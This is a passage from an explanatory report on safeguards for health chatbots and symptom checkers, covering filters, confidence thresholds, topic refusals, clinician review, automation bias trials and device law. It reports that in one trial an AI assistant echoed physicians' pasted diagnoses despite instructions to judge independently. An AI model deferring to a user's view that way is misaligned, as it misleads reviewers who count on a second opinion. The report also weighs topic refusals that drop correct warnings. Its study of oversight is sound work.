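A filter can find a diagnosis or a mention of suicide by reading the text, but it can't find a false reassurance that way. "This is usually temporary, but tell your doctor" is reasonable advice for many people with disturbed vision after a heart procedure, yet it was dangerous for the man with the transient ischaemic attack. To spot the danger, a second AI system would have to triage the patient itself, and it may well make the same mistake if it uses the same underlying model.

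*Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* gives an idea of how much a filter on wording would miss. Its researchers collected 40 answers from each of four chatbots and picked out those that raised a safety concern. They then looked for the causes, and one answer could have several:

| Chatbot | Answers with a safety concern | Failed to refer the patient as needed | Overconfident wording |
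|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Copilot | 17 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini | 25 | 15 | 19 |

A filter that blocked overconfident wording would have stopped 19 of Gemini's 25 worrying answers and none of Copilot's 17. Those answers were about crooked teeth, which are seldom an emergency, but such a filter would probably miss some dangerous answers from symptom checkers too, because a modestly worded answer can still fail to tell people to see a doctor when they should.

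A developer could instead have a second model triage every case from scratch and adopt the more urgent of the two recommendations. Suppose the second model matches the invented tool, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the second model would catch 320 of the 400 missed emergencies and send another 8,820 people to hospital who didn't need to go. If both models tend to miss the same unusual cases, as seems likely, it would catch fewer emergencies.

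### Withholding answers and refusing topics

A confidence threshold is meant to block wrong answers without judging their content. The software gets a confidence score for each answer, either by prompting the model for one or by calculating it from the model's internal probabilities, and shows the answer only if the score is high enough. Otherwise, the user gets an apology or a referral.

The well-calibrated system from the earlier table gives 100 answers at "90% sure" and 100 at "60% sure". A threshold of 75% would withhold 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones, and the error rate among the remaining answers would fall from 25% to 10%. For the system with uninformative scores, the same threshold would withhold 25 wrong answers and 75 right ones, and the error rate would stay at 25%.

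A threshold would have failed in the psychiatric triage test described earlier, because the chatbots were highly confident in every case they under-triaged.

Thresholds are even harder to use because emergencies are rare. About 99.5% of the invented tool's reassurances are right, so a perfectly calibrated version would be about 99.5% confident in them on average, and a threshold of 80% would almost never withhold one. Limiting the risk directly would make more sense, for example by withholding reassurance whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 2%. But this requires probabilities that are accurate to within a percentage point or so, and even GPT-5's stated confidence was off by an average of four points on exam questions.

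Software can refuse a whole topic without using a confidence score. It classifies the question and gives a fixed reply if the subject is on a list. Vedadi and colleagues note that Mo, a chat assistant from the telehealth platform Alan, excludes high-risk conversations.

Suppose the invented tool refuses all questions about chest pain, and that 400 of the 2,000 emergencies involve chest pain. If its sensitivity is 80% for these cases too, the refusal prevents 80 false reassurances but also removes 320 correct warnings. The developer could keep those warnings by changing the fixed reply to "go to the emergency department". That would be a very broad red-flag rule, telling everyone who asks about chest pain to go to hospital.

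Excessive refusal seems uncommon in current health chatbots, though there are few measurements. ChatGPT Health refused none of the 960 requests in the Mount Sinai test. Those requests were well-formed medical cases to be answered with one of four letters, so it had little reason to refuse.

### False alarms

Over-triage is a more common drawback of caution, and it can be large. Suppose a red-flag rule catches 200 of the invented tool's 400 missed emergencies but also wrongly flags 4,900 (5%) of the 98,000 people without an emergency. Without the rule, the tool would not have sent any of those 4,900 people to hospital.

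| Out of 100,000 consultations | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Emergencies told to wait | 400 | 200 |
| People who follow that advice and delay | 240 | 120 |
| Non-emergencies sent to emergency care | 9,800 | 14,700 |

The rule halves the number of people who delay care but causes 4,900 false alarms, or about 25 for each of the 200 emergencies it catches. Without the rule, 80 of those 200 people would have ignored the advice to wait, so it prevents 120 delays, with about 41 false alarms for each.

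The benefit could also be smaller than the table shows. In the table, everyone the rule catches goes to hospital. If only 60% of them do, 80 stay at home despite the warning, and the number of people who delay falls only from 240 to 200.

Whether 41 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they cause and how much harm the delay would have caused. For a heart attack, most people would probably accept 41 unnecessary visits. The answer is less obvious where emergency departments are already full or patients pay for the visit themselves.

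Symptom checkers often over-triage mild cases even without an added rule. ChatGPT Health's over-triage rate for stay-at-home cases was 95% when the case contained only symptoms and history, and 34% when it also included findings such as test results. For a mild sore throat, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 responses, but never did so when the case included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count. People at home seldom have such results, so the higher rate is probably closer to what they would see.

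The extra findings did not clearly help with emergencies. Under-triage was 47% without them and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only four vignettes. A developer can't count on test results to reduce both under-triage and over-triage.

A more specific rule can reduce false alarms. In the earlier headache example, 10 of 1,000 people with a bad headache have a bleed around the brain. A rule that sends everyone to hospital catches all 10 bleeds but raises 990 false alarms, or 99 for each bleed. A rule that sends only people whose pain began within seconds catches eight bleeds and raises 40 false alarms, or five for each bleed caught. It misses the other two people with bleeds, whose pain came on more slowly.

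## How does clinician review work, and what have trials found?

Filters miss a false "this can wait" because spotting it means judging the patient's condition, which a clinician can do. Health services arrange the review in four main ways:

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Delay for the patient | Clinician hours per 100,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician approves every answer before the patient sees it | Any error that shows in the transcript | Minutes to hours, for everyone | 3,300 |
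| The software passes selected cases to a clinician | Errors in the selected cases only | Minutes to hours, for those cases | 380 |
| The patient goes on to a live consultation | Also errors caused by facts the patient left out | Until the appointment | 18,300 |
| Clinicians audit a sample afterwards | Recurring errors, usually too late for the patients affected | None | 33 |

The hours are based on two minutes to review a transcript and 11 minutes for a live consultation, the median visit length in a Kenyan trial discussed below. Reviewing 100,000 consultations from the invented tool would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two clinicians working full time for a year. A clinic network could staff that, but a product as large as ChatGPT could not, because two minutes a day for each of its 40 million daily health users would occupy about 167,000 clinicians for eight hours every day.

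Requiring clinicians to approve answers in advance also delays correct warnings. If approval takes four hours, the 1,600 people whom the tool correctly advises to go to hospital get that advice four hours late. A service can avoid this by showing emergency advice immediately and holding only its other answers for review.

Sending clinicians only selected cases saves time, but how much depends on which cases the software selects. The 380 hours in the table cover only the 11,400 answers that send someone to emergency care. Reviewers could cancel many of the 9,800 false alarms among them, but they would never see the 400 missed emergencies, which are among the 88,600 reassuring answers. Reading those as well would take about 2,950 more hours. Even if reviewers caught all 400, each would take more than seven hours of reading to find. Selection works better when the dangerous cases contain recognisable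 words, as with the telehealth provider's filter for messages about suicide.

Audits have the opposite problem, because a small sample seldom contains a rare error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, audited 100 random cases from an early version of an AI tool that advises its clinicians. Reviewers found nothing harmful in the 99 cases they could assess. This suggests that harmful errors were not frequent, but their true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The invented tool misses an emergency in 0.4% of consultations, so an audit of 100 consultations would contain no missed emergency about two times in three.

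### Doctors reviewing g-AMIE's drafts

Google's g-AMIE leaves medical advice to a doctor who reviews the case later. Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement with patient actors in 60 scenarios. British guidance expects physician assistants to independently handle the conditions in half of these scenarios, but not those in the other half. The researchers favoured harder cases so that the review would matter.

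The actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. All three had to take a history without giving advice. They then wrote a case note and a draft message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps.

Twenty more experienced doctors reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They saw the full transcript, the case note and the draft message. They could edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. A separate panel of 19 doctors rated the results.

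| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first, according to an AI grader | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Panel rated the overall result poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the list of possible diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |

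g-AMIE produced the best drafts, although the clinicians were new to the task. The last row is less encouraging for review as a safeguard. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, the reviewers' edits improved the list of diagnoses in four, worsened it in 13 and did neither in the other 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 20. So the evidence that editing made the diagnoses worse is fairly weak, but there is no sign that it made them better. Edits also tended to worsen the choice of tests, though they improved the arrangements for follow-up.

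The panel judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. It thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43% of cases, and that there was too little information to decide in 7%.

These ratings may underrate the reviewers' edits. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasoning behind a diagnosis, and a rater could mark that down even if the patient's care stayed the same. Good drafts also leave less room for improvement. One of the most common edits in all three groups was to recommend a higher level of care. This edit matters most for a symptom checker, but a score for the list of diagnoses would not reflect it.

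Reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had got wrong or invented, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. Such errors were about as common in the clinicians' notes. In one note, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer who read only the note could not have noticed the omission.

Doctors took about 40% less time to review a g-AMIE case than to conduct a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier study, not the trial. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because the notes were longer, and those interviewed found the work demanding. Two minutes per case may therefore be too low. If a text consultation takes 20 minutes, a 40% shorter review takes 12, and reviewing the invented tool's 100,000 consultations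 would take 20,000 hours.

The reviewers also disliked having so few options. They could not ask the patient a quick question, and several said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate care. A reviewer who suspects that a symptom is missing from the transcript needs a way to ask the patient about it.

### Services that combine an AI intake with a clinician

Several services already combine a chatbot with clinician review, according to descriptions that Vedadi and colleagues collected. At K Health, an American virtual clinic, a chatbot interviews the patient and drafts possible diagnoses and treatments. A clinician reads the transcript and then deals with the patient directly. At Alan, a general practitioner must rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. The practitioner then reviews the whole transcript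 and writes the patient a summary.

ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and passes on only those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This protects the workers only if the software correctly identifies the questions it cannot answer.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a handover to clinicians in Boston. In the study, 100 real patients chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients their possible diagnoses, framing them as things to discuss with their clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

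A doctor also watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. Seven doctors took turns and none stopped a chat, but they stepped in three times with a remark to the patient. One remark checked for symptoms of a possible emergency, which the patient did not have, and another clarified when to seek emergency care. The third corrected an error by AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for an upcoming one.

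Doctors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about missed emergencies. Clinic staff had already judged that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Even for patients like these, the true rate of stops could be up to about 3%. The live supervision also took far too much of doctors' time for routine use, since a doctor had to follow each chat from start to finish before another clinician saw the patient.

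The handover was less reliable than the supervision. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. The surveys covered only 61% of visits, so the true share could be higher or lower. The visit was still a safeguard for those patients, because the clinician could question and examine them, but the AI's work contributed nothing to it. Two of the 100 patients never had the appointment, though neither came to harm. One had recovered, and state law did not allow the other's video visit because she was outside Massachusetts that day.

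AMIE included the eventual diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 88 of the other 98 cases, and ranked it first in 55. Doctors who did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who used AMIE received safer care than they would have without it.

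### Supervision makes people trust the advice more

Patients respond to the promise of review whether or not the reviewer catches anything. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) measured this response in 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel. Participants imagined using an app to check a mole, out of either worry or curiosity. Each saw four simulated results, one high-risk and one low-risk from an AI alone, and one of each from an AI together with a teledermatologist, a skin specialist who assesses photographs remotely.

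On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' trust averaged 77 for supervised results and 66 for the AI alone. Their odds of giving an answer that complied more closely with the advice were 1.7 times higher with supervision. What counted as complying depended on the result:

| What participants said they would do | AI alone | AI with teledermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| After a high-risk result: make a doctor's appointment the same day | 58% | 66% |
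| After a high-risk result: put off an appointment or not make one | 10% | 6% |
| After a low-risk result: only watch the mole, or do nothing | 45% | 57% |

The trial measured trust and intention. It did not test whether supervision catches errors, because the results did not come from real moles and no dermatologist reviewed them. Participants also saw supervised and unsupervised results within a few minutes of each other, which may have made the difference more noticeable than it would be in an app that always works the same way.

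The last row of the table shows why more trust is not always safer. If a low-risk result is wrong, a person who trusts it and watches the mole is worse off than one who ignores it and sees a doctor. Suppose supervision raised the odds of following the invented tool's advice by the same factor of 1.7. The share of people who follow it would rise from 60% to about 72%. If the reviewers caught none of the 400 missed emergencies, the number of people who delay care would rise from 240 to 287. The reviewers would have to catch about 66 of the emergencies, or one in six, to bring that number back to 240.

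But the extra trust applies to correct warnings too. Of the 1,600 people the tool rightly tells to go to hospital, about 1,150 would go, up from 960. With those error rates, the extra trust would do more good than harm among people with an emergency, even if the review itself achieved nothing. About 1,160 more people without an emergency would also make an unnecessary visit.

Swain and colleagues suggest that a service short of dermatologists could have them review only the high-risk results. This would increase users' trust in advice to see a doctor and could remove false alarms, but it would leave every false reassurance unchecked. They also suggest offering a review to worried users with low-risk results, which would catch some false reassurances if the people with dangerous moles are among those who worry.

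### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health used AI to check clinicians' work, reversing the usual arrangement. Its clinics rely mainly on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, and usually work without a doctor. A tool called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, checked their notes during each visit. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice they could choose to open. A red alert stayed on the screen until they acknowledged it, but they could still keep their original decision.

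Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it. Rates that high suggest the doctors applied a strict standard. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees are co-authors.

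The tool had little effect until managers pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left serious concerns unresolved almost as often as those who could not, in 35–40% of visits. Penda then fixed technical delays, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

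Clinicians who had the tool made fewer documented errors, but their patients did not clearly do better. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients did not respond.

A later randomised trial at the same network used patients' health as its main outcome, with experts deciding which patients had suffered a treatment failure within 14 days. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool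 improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

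The tool may still have helped individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited it with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect.

As in the Oxford trial, much of the potential benefit was lost because users often did not fully follow good advice, even though the users in this trial were trained clinicians. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in just 28% of the 1,000 cases.

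All of these patients had already reached a clinic. An AI that checks the clinician's work can't help someone who stayed at home on a symptom checker's advice.

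## How often do reviewers miss the AI's mistakes?

When researchers gave clinicians wrong AI advice, the clinicians reached the wrong answer in roughly four to eight cases out of ten. They would have made some of those mistakes anyway, but the wrong advice made mistakes more common. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described this bias in aviation.

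*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

### Why a wrong draft is easy to approve

Suppose the woman with the sudden headache at first tells a chatbot only that her head hurts, and it drafts advice to take painkillers and rest. A reviewer can miss the mistake in two ways. If she mentions later in the chat that the pain began within seconds, the reviewer may read that and still approve the wrong advice. If the chatbot never asks how the pain began and she doesn't say, nothing in the transcript looks alarming, so the reviewer has to notice the missing question.

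Omissions like the second are probably the bigger problem. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Omissions, such as leaving out an important test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors, though the automatic grader was strict and often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that omissions are also harder to spot than wrong statements, because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

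Checking also takes effort and rarely finds a mistake. People defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A reviewer of the invented tool's reassuring answers would see only about one missed emergency per working day. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of 5,264 assisted readings.

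### Experiments with planted errors

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *JAMA* in 2023, before LLMs were common in clinics. They asked 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge why patients in nine written cases could not breathe properly. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one.

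About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions, which regulators had hoped would expose its errors. With explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Written explanations may even make oversight worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

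*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a smaller experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

Qazi and colleagues ran the trial that most closely resembles reviewing a chatbot's advice, in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included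 how to evaluate its output critically.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Right without planted errors | Right with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | 73% (no AI) | 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
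| Qazi and colleagues | AI-trained physicians | 90.5% | 76% (half of the advice was sound) |

The last row understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because the 76% is an average over all six cases, including three where the advice was sound. If physicians did as well as the control group on those three, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, they were right in about half of the cases with flawed advice.

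The course on AI clearly didn't make the physicians immune. But everyone had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, and it was small. (Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, so six may have dropped out.)

Between 30% and 50% of the advice in these experiments was wrong, compared with 0.4% of the invented tool's answers. Real reviewers would have less reason to be suspicious, so they might miss more mistakes. But they can sometimes question the patient, which the radiologists and physicians in the experiments could not do.

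### Errors the model made itself

A planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one the model would make itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the model's own errors. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology, nearly half with at least ten years' experience after training, 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own.

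Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts also show how well they coped with the AI's errors:

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
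| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those (34%). Automation bias explains only part of the other 61. In 17 of them, the physician gave up a right answer, but in 44 the physician had been wrong from the start and so had no right answer to correct the AI with.

Physicians and the AI also tended to get the same questions wrong. Physicians' first answers were wrong on 48% of the questions the AI got wrong, and on 27% of those it got right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this overlap determines whether a second reader adds any safety.

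The physicians were worse at resisting wrong advice when they thought a source supported it. In cases where their first answer was right, they kept it 23 of 25 times when they thought no source supported the AI's wrong answer, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign this support at random, and a wrong answer that seems well sourced may also be more plausible. Still, these physicians had looked at the sources, which many lay users never do.

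### Reviewers also catch real errors

In some tasks, reviewers correct many more errors than they miss, so automation bias matters less. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a reviewer can often compare such a note with a recording or their own memory of the visit, while someone checking a symptom checker's advice has no such record of what is wrong with the patient.

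Clinicians also usually do better with AI than without it. In 9.1% of the assisted readings in the lung pathology trial, pathologists were right with AI after being wrong without it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 American physicians, found that average scores on difficult written cases rose from 75% to 82–85% with a customised version of GPT-4.

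These results show that the AI helped the clinicians. A safeguard has to work in the other direction, so the relevant comparison is between the AI with a clinician and the AI alone:

| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In the first trial, the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance. The paper gives the AI's figure as 90% in one place and 87% in another. In the second trial, the physicians corrected 31 of the AI's wrong answers but were wrong in 67 cases where the AI was right. In a randomised study of 101 American physicians, Wu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' treatment plans, but these still scored below the plans of leading models working alone.

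The physicians did know things the AI didn't. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's alone. So reviewers may be more useful if they add to the AI's draft instead of replacing it.

Like the edits to g-AMIE's drafts, test scores can fail to capture what makes review worthwhile, such as sending one person with a stroke to hospital. None of these trials measured that benefit, because none involved patients at home deciding whether to seek care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of AI support for physicians have used written cases or other structured tasks.

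Evidence from real consultations is sparse, but some of it is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments, and found that the notes of physicians who had its help were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, in which case its errors could not have misled them.

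### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

Without review, 240 of the 400 people whom the invented tool wrongly tells to wait delay care, because 60% follow its advice. Suppose a clinician's approval raises that share to 75%. Both percentages are assumptions, although the increase is in line with the mole-checking trial described earlier. The number who delay is then

400 × (1 − share of errors caught) × 0.75

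| Share of the 400 errors caught | People who delay care |
|---|---|
| No review | 240 |
| 0% | 300 |
| 10% | 270 |
| 20% | 240 |
| 34% | 198 |
| 70% | 90 |

A review that catches 70% of the errors prevents 150 delays, but one that catches less than 20% causes more delays than no review. That 20% threshold depends on how much a reviewer's approval affects whether people follow the advice. If approval raised the share who follow it to 90%, reviewers would have to catch a third of the errors to break even. If approval had no effect, catching any errors would help.

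The dermatology physicians' catch rate of 34% is above the 20% threshold, and the inexperienced radiologists' 20% is almost exactly at it. But both groups had all the information they needed, which a symptom checker's reviewer may lack. If the decisive symptom is missing from the transcript in half of the 400 cases, and reviewers catch none of those and 34% of the rest, they catch 17% overall. In that case 249 people delay care, nine more than without review.

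Reviewers can also cancel correct warnings. At a catch rate of 34%, review prevents 42 delays. If reviewers also wrongly told just 56 (3.5%) of the 1,600 people with a correct warning to wait, and 75% of those people obeyed, the 42 new delays would cancel out the gain. A service could guard against this by letting reviewers raise the urgency freely but lower it only after speaking to the patient.

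This calculation leaves out the benefit of greater trust in correct warnings, but a service could gain that trust with less risk by having clinicians endorse only its emergency advice.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

People often suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning sessions so that 27 physicians saw the AI's opinion first and 43 wrote down their own first. The physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall and the others scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

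That result isn't enough to judge a safeguard. The AI was usually right, so whoever relied on it more would tend to score higher, and the researchers planted no errors. Writing down an answer first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice, since the dermatology physicians did so and still gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases.

In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI then tended to agree with them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen an answer. To get two independent opinions, a service therefore has to hide the reviewer's answer from the model.

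Highlighting doubtful advice has better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a successor to the 2025 trial. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different model families supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged.

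The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models and participants. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

The traffic light may work less well on real errors. The researchers wrote the planted errors themselves, so three good models could easily disagree with them. If ChatGPT misses a stroke because the patient described it in an unusual way, the other models may miss it too, and the light would be green. A wrong green light could be worse than no light, because the reviewer would take it as a second opinion.

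A service can also hide the AI's least certain predictions from the reviewer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where a condition is present but goes undetected. For a symptom checker, a false negative can be a missed emergency, so hiding uncertain predictions could make the most dangerous errors more common.

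Simply urging clinicians to think again has not worked well. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, techniques for making people stop and consider alternatives, did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. The trial did not involve AI.

### Proposals without trial data

The trials described here did not test three other ideas, so the case for them rests on reasoning. One is to show reviewers the patient's own words before the AI's draft. A nurse who reads "worst headache of my life" first may form an opinion that the draft is less likely to change. But this can't help if the patient never mentioned the important symptom, so the reviewer would also need a list of the questions the chatbot didn't ask.

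Another option is to limit caseloads so that reviewers have more time for each case. Doubling the reading time for the invented tool's reassuring answers from two minutes to four would take about 2,950 extra hours per 100,000 consultations. The extra time would help reviewers who miss errors because they are skimming, but not those who lack a fact or don't know the condition.

The third idea is to mix invented cases with known errors into the reviewers' work. Adding one such case for every 50 real answers would raise the frequency of errors from about one in 220 to one in 42, which might keep reviewers alert. It would add only 2% to their workload. The service could also use these cases to estimate how many errors its reviewers catch. If they caught 34 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 25% and 44%, above the 20% needed to break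 even in the example. Their rate for the tool's own errors could be lower, especially if the planted cases always include the symptom that reveals the error.

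## What does the law require of these safeguards?

Most laws that apply to symptom checkers require a notice to the user, a human reviewer, or no safeguard. Medical device law is the main exception, because it can require developers to show that their safeguards work. But developers can often avoid the strictest parts of that law, partly by how they describe a product's purpose.

### Intended use and the "not medical advice" notice

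American, European and British law all define a medical device mainly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. For example, under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), an app that turns a phone into a magnifying glass is not a device if its maker doesn't specifically intend it for medical purposes. But the FDA does regulate magnifiers meant for people with impaired vision.

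Regulators infer a product's intended use largely from the maker's own words. In Britain they look at the labelling, instructions and promotional material, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) on a meeting held there in February 2026. American rules also take account of the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

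A "not medical advice" notice therefore warns the user and is also evidence that the maker did not intend the product to diagnose anyone. Under the FDA's policy, for example, software that displays scans at hospital staff meetings is not a device, and so falls outside the rules, if it isn't meant for diagnosis and shows a permanent on-screen notice saying so.

The MHRA has told developers that disclaimers in their terms and conditions will not exempt software that is otherwise a medical device, Out-Law News reports. Delegates at the 2026 workshop also thought that a product's actual function and risks should decide whether it counts as a medical device.

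A company's lawyers would probably want a broad disclaimer that covers every answer, while users need a specific one next to a doubtful answer. This may be one reason why disclaimers remain in terms of service even though chatbots have largely dropped them from their answers.

### United States: devices that the FDA leaves alone

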